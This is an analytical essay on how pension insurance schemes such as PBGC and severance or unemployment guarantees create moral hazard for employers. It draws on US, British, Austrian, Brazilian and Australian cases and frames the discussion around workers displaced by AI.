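In the early 2000s PBGC's losses were so heavy that Coronado and Liang described its finances as the worst in its history. It has since recovered, and at the end of September 2025 its single-employer programme had $152.3 billion in assets and $90.0 billion in liabilities, a surplus of $62.2 billion. (A separate programme covers plans that several employers share.) That financial year, the single-employer programme collected $4.1 billion in premiums and earned $6.6 billion on its investments. The 28 underfunded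 plans that ended that year held about 56 cents for each dollar they owed and cost the programme $464 million. PBGC expects the surplus to last for at least the next decade in every scenario it has modelled.

The incentive to underfund remains despite the surplus. Premiums were nearly nine times the cost of that year's new failures, and most of that money must have come from employers that were never likely to fail. An employer with a full fund can avoid future premiums by closing its plan and paying everyone what it owes, but one with a large shortfall can't afford to. This is adverse selection, which can occur in this compulsory scheme because the law requires employers to insure the pensions they offer but doesn't require them to offer any.

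Many employers have stopped offering defined-benefit pensions. *Retirement Plans* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 27% of private-sector workers took part in a single-employer defined-benefit plan in 1975, and about 5% did in 2023. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Calls Attention to Need for Improving PBGC Single-Employer Premium-Setting Process* warns that the premium structure may discourage employers from sponsoring pensions. But premiums are unlikely to be the main cause. The flat premium was still only $35 in 2012, after participation had been falling for decades, and the people the GAO consulted pointed to rising costs, financial volatility and weaker unions.

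The Pension Protection Fund, Britain's equivalent of PBGC, has chosen not to charge conventional defined-benefit schemes a levy for 2027/28, according to its *PPF will not impose a levy on schemes for 2027/28*. This ends the overcharging of safe employers, but it also means that a badly funded scheme pays no more than a fully funded one. PBGC does not have the same freedom to waive its charges. It has already set its 2027 rates under a formula in federal law, according to its *What's New for Employers & Practitioners* (2026).

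### Guaranteeing severance or retraining

A government could offer a similar guarantee for promises that employers make to workers whose jobs AI may take. The claims processor is counting on $23,000 in severance pay. If her employer goes bankrupt before paying it, she becomes one of many creditors and may get little. She probably doesn't know how likely a bankruptcy is. A guarantee would protect her from a loss she did nothing to cause.

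Guaranteeing severance pay would also give employers a put option, as pension insurance does, and probably a more expensive one. An underfunded pension fund might hold 70 cents for each dollar it owes, but an employer can promise severance without setting anything aside. If 1,000 people are each owed $23,000 when the company fails, the guarantor must pay the full $23 million. At PBGC's variable rate, the premium on a wholly unfunded promise of $23,000 would be $1,196 a year, well above the $751 cap.

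Pension debts build up over decades, whether or not the employer is in trouble, but severance falls due when a company dismisses people. A company that closes therefore owes severance to its whole workforce at once. If AI-run competitors take customers away from a whole industry, many employers could fail in the same year, each leaving behind its entire severance bill. PBGC already faces a milder version of this problem, because its risks are concentrated in certain industries and a single large failure can cost it more than many small ones.

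PBGC pays pensions month by month over many years, so it could run a deficit in 2004 and still send out the cheques. A severance guarantor would have to pay most of its claims at once, and a new fund would have no surplus like PBGC's $62 billion to draw on. It would need a line of credit from the Treasury or a large reserve before the first wave of failures.

The experience of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) suggests that a premium based only on the size of the unfunded promise would have the least effect on the employers most likely to fail. Charging employers according to their chance of failure would be fairer to everyone else, but a steep increase could bankrupt a struggling company and eliminate more jobs. There may be no good premium to charge by that stage, so it is better to collect while the employer is still healthy.

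The simplest way to do so is to make employers fund the promise as workers earn it. If severance is one week's pay for each year of service, the employer would put about $1,150 a year into an account in the claims processor's name. That money would be safe if the company went bankrupt, so the state would have nothing to guarantee. Marcus likewise noted that defined-contribution pensions, in which the employer pays into an account without promising a particular pension, neither need nor get PBGC insurance. The drawback is that the employer loses the use of the money, which might have paid for new equipment or kept people on through a bad year. Congress originally made pension funding rules somewhat lenient for that reason, and companies near bankruptcy were able to exploit this.

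Making severance compulsory would also stop safe employers from leaving the scheme, as they can in the pension system. If severance were voluntary, a healthy company could avoid premiums and deposits by promising none, and the guarantor would be left with the employers least likely to keep their promises.

A promise of retraining is harder to guarantee than severance because its value is less certain. An employer might promise "suitable retraining" to everyone whose job AI takes, at no immediate cost. If the employer then fails, the guarantor has to decide whether the promise means a $500 online course or a two-year degree, and former employees have an incentive to argue for the degree. A guarantee would need to cover a fixed sum, such as the $4,000 for the fraud-investigation course, which the employer could then fund in advance as it would severance.

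## Pension promises made and shifted as employers fail

The owners of a weak company can skip a pension contribution without anyone's consent. They can shift far more onto the insurer, PBGC, if their workers cooperate, and the workers may gain too. A company and its union decide in their talks how large the pension promise is and which events make it due. PBGC takes no part in these talks, though it may have to pay.

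### Higher pensions in place of wages

Suppose the claims processor's employer is in trouble and 1,000 of its workers want a raise. Instead of a raise, it offers them an extra $100 a month in pension from age 65. That is worth about $5,000 today to a typical worker, who gives up $4,000 in wages for it. The company doesn't set aside money for the extra pension right away, and there is a 30% chance it will fail before it does.

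If PBGC guarantees the whole increase, the workers gain $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. The company saves $4 million in wages in return for a promise that will cost it $3.5 million on average, so it gains $500,000. PBGC loses $1.5 million on average, which equals the combined gain of the workers and the company.

When the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers's pension plan for members of the United Auto Workers ended in 1985, the fund held less than 2% of what it owed. Yet the company had never broken the funding rules, according to Ippolito (1989), then PBGC's chief economist, in *The Economics of Pension Insurance*. The plan cost PBGC $145 million in 1986 dollars.

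The Allis-Chalmers case does not show that workers had accepted lower wages in exchange for their pensions, and the broader evidence for such trades is indirect. In a 2003 letter to two senators, PBGC's director, Steven Kandarian, wrote that union-negotiated plans accounted for at least 71% of the value of PBGC's claims between 1975 and 2002. But unions were also strong in steel and carmaking, where employers had many other reasons to fail.

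The main remedy is to phase in the guarantee over five years. As the Congressional Research Service explains, PBGC covers none of an increase that an employer adopted less than a year before the plan ended. After that, for each full year, it covers 20% of the increase or $20 a month, whichever is greater. If the claims processor's employer fails two years after the deal, PBGC covers $40 of the extra $100. The offer is then worth about $4,100 to each worker, barely more than the wages it replaces. If the danger is that the company will fail within a year, the offer is worth only $3,500, and the workers would do better to refuse it.

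The phase-in doesn't limit promises made more than five years before a failure, and many companies decline for longer than that. A stricter approach is to make weak companies pay for new promises immediately. In 2003 PBGC described to Congress a proposal to ban unfunded benefit increases by employers with both a poor credit rating and a severely underfunded plan. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 introduced a similar restriction, based on how well funded the plan is.

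### Pensions that fall due when a plant closes

Shutdown benefits are extra pension payments a worker receives if the plant closes or the employer lays her off permanently. They are the closest thing in pension history to a promise of money for displaced workers.

Kandarian's letter described the version common in the steel industry. When a steelworks closed, a worker as young as 42 could immediately draw the monthly pension she would normally have received at 62, plus a supplement of $400 a month until she reached 62. If her pension was $1,000 a month, she would receive $336,000 by age 62. She would keep the money even if she found a job at another steelworks the following week.

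Shutdown benefits were cheap to promise because employers did not have to fund them until a plant closed and paid PBGC no premium for the risk. After a closure, employers generally had five to seven years to fund the benefits. That worked if the company shut one plant and stayed in business, but not if it shut them all. In 2003, fewer than 5% of workers in insured plans had shutdown benefits, but PBGC's potential exposure to those benefits was more than $15 billion.

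Shutdown benefits can protect jobs at a healthy company by making closure expensive. That protection fades near bankruptcy because the owners expect the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation to pay. A 50-year-old who would get a full pension if the plant closed also has less reason to accept a pay cut that might keep it open.

PBGC guaranteed much of the shutdown benefit, but only if the plant closed before the pension plan ended, so a few weeks' difference in timing could be worth a great deal of money. In 1986 the steelmaker LTV was bankrupt and likely to close many plants. PBGC estimated that shutdown benefits could add $300 million to $700 million to LTV's pension debts, of which the insurance would cover up to $500 million. PBGC went to court to end the plans before the plants closed, and succeeded in January 1987. Kandarian later called such races to the courthouse "an unsatisfactory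 way to do business".

The 2006 act removed most of the incentive to rush a plant closure or a plan termination. The guarantee now phases in over five years from the date of the closure, so if a plant closes two years before the plan ends, PBGC guarantees 40% of the shutdown benefit. A last-minute closure adds nothing to what PBGC owes. But workers get least when the whole company collapses at once, even if they accepted lower wages years earlier in exchange for the promise.

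### A new plan on top of the insurance

Workers usually lose part of their expected pension when PBGC takes over their plan, because they stop earning benefits under it and the guarantee leaves out some of what the employer promised. Ippolito estimated the total loss at 25% to 75% of what the pension would have been worth if the plan had continued. This loss is a form of coinsurance, and it gives workers a strong reason to oppose ending the plan.

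A follow-on plan removes that reason. If PBGC pays $1,000 of a $1,200 monthly pension, the employer can set up a new plan that pays the other $200. The worker still receives the full $1,200, but PBGC now pays most of what the employer promised.

In 1979, Alloytek's pension fund was about $4 million short of the benefits that the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) guaranteed. The company agreed with the United Auto Workers to end the plan, start new ones and make up whatever the workers lost. PBGC refused to accept the termination until Alloytek promised not to set up a similar plan for those workers before September 1986.

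LTV's case was far larger. Its steel subsidiary had $2.3 billion in unfunded pension promises, of which PBGC insured about $2.1 billion. Union contracts prevented LTV from ending two of its three plans itself, so it told PBGC that it could no longer fund them fully, and PBGC ended all three. LTV and the United Steelworkers then negotiated new arrangements that left retirees about as well off as before and replaced 75% of the lost shutdown benefits.

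In September 1987 PBGC used its power to restore a terminated plan, which makes the employer responsible for the pensions again. PBGC said it did so mainly because the follow-on plans abused the insurance and LTV's finances had improved. LTV refused to comply and won in two lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for PBGC in 1990. The majority found it reasonable to think that workers would resist a termination less if a follow-on plan could make up their losses.

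Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed, arguing that an employer may make the decisions that ruin a plan years before PBGC ends it, when workers can't count on their union winning a replacement. The majority replied that those decisions do not always come so early. Neither side had measured how workers behave, and the Court deferred to PBGC's judgement. But LTV's replacement deal came within months of the termination, and a union that had seen one such deal approved could reasonably expect another.

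Restoration works only if the employer can afford the pensions. PBGC's victory kept LTV responsible for its pensions for about 15 years, but much of the debt still ended up with PBGC. LTV went bankrupt again, and PBGC took over its plans in 2002 at a cost of about $1.9 billion, according to Brannick's *At the Crossroads of Three Codes*.

### Leaving pensions behind in bankruptcy

A company can also pass its pensions to PBGC in bankruptcy while the business keeps operating, sometimes under new owners. In its last report before its pension plan ended, Bethlehem Steel stated that the plan was 84% funded. By the measure that applies when a plan ends, it was 45% funded and $4.3 billion short. PBGC put its own loss at $3.9 billion.

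The investor Wilbur Ross's International Steel Group bought the mills of both LTV and Bethlehem. Brannick cites a report that the purchases depended on both companies going bankrupt and leaving their pensions with PBGC. In 2004 the group agreed to be taken over for $4.5 billion, and Ross stood to make an estimated $300 million from the deal.

In effect, the insurance helped pay for the industry's reorganisation. This may not have been a bad outcome. If no buyer would take the mills with the pensions attached, PBGC might have faced the same pension bill while more steelworkers lost their jobs. But rivals that had funded their pensions properly then had to compete with mills that had shed theirs, while paying premiums to the insurer that had taken those pensions over.

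A company that wants to end its pension plan and keep operating must generally show a bankruptcy court that it could not stay in business with the plan in place. If the court agrees, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation can claim the plan's shortfall from the company, but most of that claim ranks with those of other unsecured creditors. Ippolito put the agency's past recoveries at around 10% of what it claimed.

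The cap on guaranteed benefits limits the damage. For plans that end in 2026, the cap is $60,760 a year for someone who retires at 60, about a third less than at 65. It therefore affects airline pilots, who have large pensions and retire early, much more than claims processors. At United Airlines, PBGC's limits reduced the pensions of 9,800 of the 14,100 people in the pilots' plan. At Bethlehem, they affected 17,200 of 91,100 people.

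Across 500 failed plans that PBGC studied, 84% of members received their full pensions, and the rest lost 24% on average. Even with its limits, PBGC's guarantee therefore protects most pensioners well, but it leaves most workers with little reason to fight a termination. This weakens the Supreme Court's argument about resistance, at least for workers who have already earned most of their pensions.

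Giving PBGC higher priority among creditors would put pressure on lenders instead. Brannick proposed a claim on the company's assets that would grow with the pension shortfall. Ippolito considered putting pensions ahead of all other debts until 75% of promised benefits were covered. Banks would then charge more to lend to a company with an underfunded plan, well before it failed. The higher interest could also cause a company to fail when it might have recovered.

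### Pursuing the former owner

When an underfunded plan ends, US law makes every company under the same ownership liable for the whole shortfall. An owner can try to avoid this by selling the weak business first.

In 1977 the manufacturer International Harvester owned an unprofitable steel division, Wisconsin Steel. Closing it would have left Harvester with about $86 million in unfunded pensions. The company sold the division to subsidiaries of Envirodyne, which had a net worth of $8.5 million and no experience making steel, and lent the buyer most of the price. Wisconsin Steel went bankrupt in 1980, when its pension plans were $55 million short of the benefits guaranteed by the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC). PBGC sued Harvester, arguing that the main purpose of the sale was to get rid of the pensions, and the case was still unresolved eight years later.

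Since 1986, PBGC has been able to pursue a former owner who sold a business if a principal purpose of the sale was to evade pension debts and the plan ends within five years. But motive is hard to prove, because an owner can nearly always point to another reason for selling a business that loses money.

Under the Pensions Act 2004 and later amendments, Britain's Pensions Regulator can order an employer's former owners, including individuals, to pay into a pension scheme if they did something that seriously harmed members' chances of receiving their pensions. The regulator does not always have to prove that they meant to avoid the employer's debt to the scheme, but it must show that the order is reasonable.

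The best-known case is BHS, a department-store chain. Sir Philip Green's retail group sold it for £1 in 2015 to a buyer with no retail experience, and it collapsed the next year. Its pension schemes had about 19,000 members and were £571 million short of what an insurance company would have charged to take them over. The regulator began proceedings, and in 2017 Green agreed to pay up to £363 million. Members could then join a new scheme that gave them the starting pensions BHS had promised. The Pension Protection Fund would have cut these by at least 10% for most members below pension age.

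The settlement recovered a much larger share of the shortfall than PBGC usually gets from a bankrupt company. However, Green was a billionaire facing public anger and a parliamentary campaign to remove his knighthood, so the regulator's powers may not fully explain the recovery. Those powers would also have achieved little against an owner with no money.

### The 2021 rescue

PBGC's other insurance programme covers multiemployer plans, in which several companies pay into one pension fund under union contracts. These plans are common in trucking and construction. By 2020 the programme had a deficit of $63.7 billion, and PBGC expected it to run out of money in about 2026.

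The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 gave the most troubled plans enough money to pay full pensions through 2051, and they do not have to repay it. By May 15, 2026, PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans with 1.8 million members, or roughly $43,000 per member. By October it had approved 173 plans, according to Education & Workforce Committee Democrats' *Congressional Democrats Saved More Than 1,837,500 Pensions, Protected Nearly 11,000 Businesses* (2026).

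The cost may still grow. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that an appeals court had opened the programme to plans that had already ended, and that an estimated 123 of them could apply. Twenty-two such plans have since accused PBGC of unlawfully keeping them from $450 million, according to Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program*.

Supporters argue that the money went to people who had done nothing wrong. A retired truck driver could not have made his former employers pay more into the fund. The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that, without the rescue, 1.2 million people in the first 98 plans would have lost 41% of their benefits on average. PBGC's ordinary guarantee would have been a poor substitute because, for these plans, it stops at $12,870 a year for someone with 30 years' service. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and the US Chamber of Commerce both supported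 the rescue.

Two Republican members of Congress, Virginia Foxx and Rick Allen, called Congress's pension rescue an "ill-conceived taxpayer-funded bailout". About a decade earlier, the Mercatus Center's *The "Other" Pension Crisis* had warned that employers and governments that run pension plans have an incentive to hide shortfalls and shift the risk to others. It argued that states would be unlikely to fix their own pension funds unless the federal government convincingly ruled out a bailout. Under the law that created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the United States is not liable for the agency's debts. Congress paid anyway, which will make future statements of this kind harder to believe.

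Both arguments have merit, because the retirees and the people who underfunded the plans were mostly different people. Congress could have better separated the two groups by protecting pensions only up to a generous limit. Paying every pension in full prevented hardship but also removed the coinsurance. But full payment did not free every employer of its debts. Yellow, a bankrupt trucking company, still owes billions for leaving its pension plans, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Yellow Corp. Ch. 11 Pension Liabilities*.

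Restoring one group's pensions also encourages others to ask for the same. When the pension plans of the car-parts maker Delphi failed in 2009, General Motors, its former parent, topped up the pensions of many union members, as it had promised in 1999. Salaried staff had no such promise and got nothing extra. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit Reductions to Participants in Delphi Pension Plans* (2026) reports that they lost in court and then turned to Congress, where opponents of a 2022 bill said that bailing them out would set a "damning precedent". In June 2026 the White House asked for $1 billion to restore their pensions, according to PLANSPONSOR's *White House Seeks $1B to Restore Delphi Pensions*.

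### Severance and transition promises

An employer that expects AI to ruin its business could offer better severance instead of a raise. Doubling the claims processor's severance to two weeks' pay per year of service would increase it from $23,000 to about $46,000, at no immediate cost. If nobody guarantees the payment, she bears the risk that the company fails first, and she would be wise to ask for the raise. If the state pays severance that insolvent firms owe, she and her employer can both gain at the state's expense. A five-year phase-in would work here much as it does for pensions.

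A promise of two years' pay for anyone whose department AI replaces would closely resemble a shutdown benefit. While the company is healthy, the promise discourages it from replacing people. If AI-run competitors put the company out of business, phasing in the guarantee would protect the guarantor but not the workers, so the employer should have to fund this promise in advance too.

Follow-on plans would be harder to copy with severance, which is a single payment and leaves no plan to restore. But a group of companies could let one subsidiary fail, leave the guarantor to pay the workers' severance, and rehire them at another subsidiary with a bonus for whatever the guarantee didn't cover. The guarantor would need the power to recover its money from the company that rehired them.

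Employers that replace workers with AI could find it easier to leave their promises behind than steelmakers did. A steelmaker can't move its mills, but an insurer could transfer its customers and its AI system to a new company within months, leaving the old company with the claims processors and the severance it owed them. Making every company under the same ownership liable would stop the simplest version of this. To stop a sale to an outsider with no money, the guarantor would also need powers like those Britain's pensions regulator used against Philip Green.

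## Severance pay and charges on employers who dismiss

Severance can change what workers do even when the employer is certain to pay it. Suppose the claims processor's manager earns $78,000 a year, or $1,500 a week. With 20 years of service, he would get $30,000 if the company dismissed him and nothing if he resigned. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will close his department in a year. Another insurer now offers him a job at $82,000.

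If he takes the job, he earns $164,000 over the next two years. If he waits and the company dismisses him, he expects to spend three months out of work and then find a job at his old salary. Allowing for the 20% chance that he keeps his job, he would earn an average of $140,400 in wages by waiting. He would also have an 80% chance of receiving $30,000, worth $24,000 on average. Waiting leaves him $400 better off, so he turns down a job that would have paid him $23,600 more in wages.

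In general, let p be the chance of dismissal, S the severance, and G what a worker would gain by leaving if there were no severance. The worker stays if

pS > G

Severance has little effect on whether people leave safe jobs. If the manager's chance of dismissal were 10%, his severance would be worth only $3,000 to him on average, and he would take the offer. Severance therefore deters people mainly from leaving jobs that are about to disappear, and it most strongly deters those with the longest service.

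Employers sometimes want severance pay to keep workers from leaving. The insurer needs people to process claims until the AI system is ready, and staff who would lose their severance by resigning are likely to stay until then. If it doesn't need the manager to stay another year, the insurer could pay him $10,000 to resign now. He would be $9,600 better off than if he waited, and the insurer would save an average of $14,000 in severance. But the offer would reveal that the department is likely to close, which the insurer may want to keep secret.

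### Austria's portable accounts

Austria removed the penalty for resigning from jobs that began on or after January 1, 2003. In earlier jobs, employers owed severance to workers they dismissed but not to those who quit, except at retirement. A dismissed worker got nothing in the first three years, then two months' pay, rising in steps to nine months' pay after 20 years and twelve after 25. Employers could therefore save money by dismissing workers just before a step. Dismissing someone just before her third anniversary, for example, saved two months' pay.

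In jobs that began on or after that date, the employer instead pays 1.53% of salary into an account from the second month. The worker keeps the account whether she resigns or loses her job, and can take it to her next employer.

*Beyond Severance Pay* (Kettemann, Kramarz and Zweimüller, 2016) compares people hired in the three years before the change with people hired in the three years after. The sample is workers at firms with more than 30 employees that closed within a single month. All had joined 3 to 3.5 years before the closure and stayed at least a year. The share who left before the closure was 6.1 percentage points higher under the new rules, an increase of 22%. Just before the closure, workers under the new rules were 3.2 percentage points more likely to have a job at another firm.

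A change in the economy might have produced the same result, so the study also compared each year's recruits with the next year's. The share leaving early rose by 5.9 percentage points between the recruits of 2002 and those of 2003, when the rules changed. None of the other five comparisons showed a significant difference.

At firms that later dismissed many people, workers left sooner under the new rules only if their age, pay and experience put them at higher risk of dismissal. This fits the condition above that severance discourages people from quitting only when they think they may lose their jobs. People who started in shrinking industries were also about twice as likely to move to a growing one.

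Kettemann and colleagues warned that this comparison was "by no means causal", because firms choose when to close and the new rules may have affected that choice. For example, if enough people leave a struggling firm early, it may never need a mass dismissal and so drops out of the comparison. The later version of the study, *Job mobility and creative destruction* (2017), used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump in behaviour at the cut-off date for the new rules, and again found a substantial increase in job mobility. Austria therefore provides fairly strong evidence that people stay in failing firms when they would lose their severance pay by quitting.

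With an Austrian account, the claims manager would have about $23,900 after 20 years at his current salary, before interest. He would keep it either way, so he would take the better job.

The accounts have two drawbacks. Dismissed workers with long service usually get less than before. After 25 years, the contributions add up to about four and a half months' pay before interest, compared with twelve months' pay under the old rules. The accounts also give employers no reason to delay automation, because they have already paid the contributions and dismissing someone costs them nothing extra.

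### Schedules, actual losses and savings

The economist Donald Parsons compared severance with two alternatives in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* (Parsons, 2023). Severance follows a schedule that sets the payment in advance, based on a worker's pay and years of service. Under actual-loss insurance, such as wage insurance, the payment depends on what she earns in her next job. A savings account pays out whatever the employer has put in.

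The table shows what each scheme would pay a claims processor with 20 years' service and a salary of $60,000. The wage insurance covers half the wage gap for two years. The savings account figure uses the Austrian rate and excludes interest.

| Scheme | Dismissed, new job at $60,000 | Dismissed, new job at $40,000 | Resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance of one week's pay per year | $23,000 | $23,000 | $0 |
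| Wage insurance | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Savings account | $18,400 | $18,400 | $18,400 |

A severance schedule works reasonably well on average, because losses rise almost in a straight line with years of service. But it fits individuals badly, overpaying those who quickly find equally good work and underpaying those who never do. In a sample of young American men in 1981 and 1982, 34% of those laid off took a real pay cut of at least 10%, but so did 29% of those who quit and 19% of those who stayed in the same job. Older workers' pay is probably less erratic.

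Parsons considers actual-loss insurance ideal in theory because it can match each person's loss. But it weakens the incentive to look for a well-paid job. It also gives employers that hire many displaced workers a reason to offer lower wages and better benefits, since the insurance makes up some of the lost pay. He suggests paying nothing for the first two years and then covering losses for a few years, for example years three to six. This would direct the money to people with lasting losses, and the delay would make workers less tempted to accept a low wage. But workers who can't pay their rent soon after losing their jobs would get nothing from the insurance for two years.

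Workers have little reason to game a savings account because the money is their own. But savings do not move money from workers who keep their jobs to those who lose them. Suppose each of 100 claims processors has a 10% chance of losing $60,000. Insurance can cover them all for $6,000 each. If they each save $6,000 instead, the ten who lose their jobs have a tenth of what they need. Parsons therefore ranks savings below insurance for losses that are large and rare. If AI displaced 80 of the 100, insurance would cost $48,000 each, and the case for it over saving would be much weaker.

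Severance also affects how long people stay out of work. In Norway, Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2013) compared workers on either side of age 50, the age at which they became eligible for a lump sum. A payment worth 1.2 months' earnings reduced the share back in work after a year by about eight percentage points. The payment does not shrink when someone finds a job, so it doesn't directly reward staying unemployed. The effect appeared only among people without much wealth, which suggests that the money let them turn down jobs they would otherwise have had to take. The effect is large for such a small sum, so any judgment of the payment depends heavily on whether these workers found better jobs.

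### Dismissals staged for the benefits

An employer and a worker can both profit from staging a dismissal only if someone else pays at least part of the cost.

Until March 2015, Brazilians could draw unemployment benefits for three to five months after at least six months in a formal job. The money came mainly from a tax on firms' sales, so firms did not pay more tax for dismissing more people. The government then raised the requirement for first-time claimants to 18 months of formal work in the previous 24. Van Doornik, Schoenherr and Skrastins (2023), in *Strategic Formal Layoffs*, used this reform to find that eligibility for benefits raised formal layoffs by 11%. Most of the extra layoffs involved people who moved into informal jobs, which employers do not report to the state.

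An earlier draft, *Unemployment Insurance, Strategic Unemployment, and Firm-Worker Collusion*, compared workers just above and just below six months' service, before and after the reform. Before the reform, employers were more likely to rehire workers they had dismissed at six months, both just as the benefits ran out and nine or ten months after the dismissal. Workers could claim only once every 16 months, so someone who returned at the later point and worked another six months could claim again.

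These patterns vanished after the reform, when workers with six months' service lost their eligibility. They also did not appear among people who had already claimed at least twice, whom the reform didn't affect. The draft attributes about a fifth of the extra dismissals to this precise timing. Employers were also less likely to hire a replacement when the dismissed worker could claim benefits, which suggests that some dismissed workers never stopped working for the same employer.

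Employers seem to have taken their share through lower wages. After the reform made benefits harder to get, the wages of affected workers rose by 0.5% to 0.8% more than those of other workers. Van Doornik and colleagues estimated from this that workers who colluded had been passing about half of their benefits to the firm.

Brazilian employers had to pay a penalty for dismissing a worker, worth 8% to 19% of the benefits the worker could expect, but 80% of the penalty went to the worker. An employer and worker acting together therefore lost only the remaining fifth, or 1.6% to 3.8% of the benefits. Raising severance would do little to prevent staged dismissals because the two sides can share it, so a charge paid to the state is a much better deterrent.

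The Brazilian results come from a recession, and the patterns were strongest where informal work was common. Recent studies of richer countries, which the draft reviews, found little sign of dismissals timed to workers' eligibility for benefits, except where benefits were very generous or served as a bridge to early retirement. An American insurer would have trouble employing claims processors off the books, but it could dismiss one, wait while she drew 26 weeks of benefits, and rehire her as a contractor to check the AI system's decisions. A rule that reclaims some of the benefits when a former employer or its affiliate rehires someone within a year would make this less profitable. It would also discourage some genuine rehiring, so the rule should recover the money from the employer, not the worker.

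### Buyouts attract the people who can leave most easily

In a voluntary buyout, an employer offers money to anyone who agrees to resign. This can free people who, like the claims manager, are waiting for severance. It also leads to adverse selection. Suppose three claims processors would lose $5,000, $20,000 and $60,000 by leaving. An offer of $30,000 attracts the first two, who get more than they lose, while the third stays.

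Much of the experience with buyouts comes from governments that cut staff in state-owned companies and ministries. *Cross-Country Evidence on Public Sector Retrenchment* (Haltiwanger and Singh, 1999) surveyed 41 programmes in 37 developing and transition economies, relying mainly on internal World Bank documents and interviews with World Bank staff. At the Kot Addu power plant in Pakistan, the most productive workers took the buyout, according to *Adverse Selection and Targeting* by PPIAF, a body that advises governments on private investment in infrastructure. The offer was five months' basic pay per year of service for most staff, but only three months' pay per year for officers.

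The Sri Lanka Transport Board paid employees to leave and rehired them at almost the same time. PPIAF's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Labor Programs* treats a high rate of rehiring as a sign that a programme has failed, and advises governments to allow for it when estimating savings. These are old cases from public employers, which often face less pressure to control costs than private ones. They show that both problems occur, but not how common they would be at a private insurer.

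Adverse selection is bad for the employer but can be good for its workers as a group. If the company needs only one of the three claims processors, the buyout leaves the job with the one who would lose most without it. The two who leave lose a total of $25,000 before compensation. If the company had kept the first processor and dismissed the other two, the loss would have been $80,000. An employer that wants to keep particular people can restrict the offer to jobs it plans to abolish and require anyone who returns within two years to repay part of the money. But if AI is going to replace all three, the buyout doesn't reduce their total loss, and it pays the most per dollar of loss to the person who needs it least.

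### Leaving severance to the Australian state

Employers can also avoid severance by becoming insolvent before they pay it. Australia has insured workers against this since 2000. Its Fair Entitlements Guarantee covers up to 13 weeks of unpaid wages, accrued leave, up to five weeks' pay in place of notice, and redundancy pay of up to four weeks for each full year of service. The government then takes the workers' place among the company's creditors to try to recover the money, and taxpayers cover any shortfall.

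The guarantee's average annual cost more than tripled, from A$70.7 million in the four years to June 2009 to A$235.3 million in the four years to June 2018, according to a Parliament of Australia digest on a bill to curb misuse of the scheme. In one form of misuse, called "phoenixing", the owners move a company's assets to a new company for less than they are worth, put the old one into liquidation and carry on the same business. The old company keeps the debts, including what it owes its workers. Australia's Treasury called the guarantee a moral hazard.

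It's unclear how much of the increase came from misuse. The government blamed a few cases of deliberate misuse for more than A$100 million over "the last few years". Even if all of that fell within the four years to June 2018, A$100 million would be only about 15% of the increase over the earlier period. More insolvencies, higher wages and undetected misuse could all have contributed to the rest.

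In 2000, Australia made it a crime to enter into a deal intended to avoid workers' entitlements. No criminal prosecution or civil claim under these provisions succeeded in the next 18 years. Intention is hard to prove, as the US Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) found when it challenged International Harvester's sale of its steel division. The *Corporations Amendment (Strengthening Protections for Employee Entitlements) Act 2019* extended the offence to recklessness (Global Workplace Insider, *new laws in force to prevent sharp corporate practices of employers*, 2019). Under the bill, a director who knew that a deal created a substantial risk to workers' entitlements, and had no good reason to take that risk, could be guilty without meaning to harm anyone.

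The bill also let courts order other companies in the same group to contribute, and it allowed directors to be disqualified if they had repeatedly left the state to pay workers' entitlements. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Fair Entitlements Guarantee Recovery Program* funds some of the legal work to recover what the guarantee has paid out, and since July 2024 it has also pursued certain unpaid pension contributions.

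Broader offences could deter people from buying the healthy half of a failing company, since the purchase may save hundreds of jobs but leave the other half unable to pay severance. However, the test of whether the risk was justified gives courts some room to distinguish a rescue from a phoenix.

Severance funded in advance, as in Austria's accounts, would leave much less to fight over.

### Charging employers for the benefits their workers draw

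Experience rating means charging an employer more when its past dismissals or claims have cost the insurer more. American states finance unemployment insurance this way, setting each employer's tax rate by its record.

Suppose the claims processor would draw $800 a week in benefits for 26 weeks, or $20,800, and her employer would later repay 60% of it through higher taxes. Dismissing her would then cost the company $12,480, more than the $12,000 it saved in the earlier example by installing the AI system a year sooner. The company would do better to wait if she used the extra year to find another job and never claimed, because it would then avoid the charge. The charge would also reduce the joint gain from a staged dismissal from $20,800 to $8,320.

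But states cap the tax rate, so an employer already at the maximum pays nothing more for its next dismissal, much as PBGC's capped premium stops rising with the largest pension shortfalls. The tax also depends on the size of the payroll, which shrinks when an employer automates jobs. Suppose an insurer replaces 950 of its 1,000 workers, and its state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay at no more than 10%. If each of the 950 draws $20,800 in benefits, the total is almost $20 million, but with 50 people left, the insurer pays at most $50,000 a year in tax. Basing the tax on the payroll before the dismissals would fix this, provided the company was still solvent when the tax came due.

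Van Doornik and colleagues note that research going back to Martin Feldstein's work in 1978 has found temporary layoffs to be more common when employers do not bear the full cost of them. This is good reason to think that employers respond to the tax. But an employer making a temporary layoff expects to take people back, and can often keep them on through a slack month instead. A company that no longer needs a claims department saves the department's wages every year by closing it, so a charge of the same size would probably prevent fewer dismissals.

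Experience rating also gives employers a reason to contest valid claims. Some employers have avoided the tax by moving their staff to a new company with a clean record. In 2004, Congress required states to prohibit this practice.

France introduced a similar charge in seven industries in September 2022, mainly to discourage the repeated use of short contracts. An employer's contribution to unemployment insurance, normally 4.05% of pay, could fall to 3% or rise to 5.05%, depending on how its separation rate compared with its industry's median. For a company with a payroll of €40 million, the difference between the lowest and highest rates was €820,000 a year.

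A charge of this kind would do little to slow automation if a whole industry automated at once. If every insurer dismissed a third of its staff in the same year, the industry median would rise too, and a typical insurer would still pay the normal rate. The French formula also leaves out resignations, so a company can improve its score by pressing people to resign. Those workers would then lose their severance.

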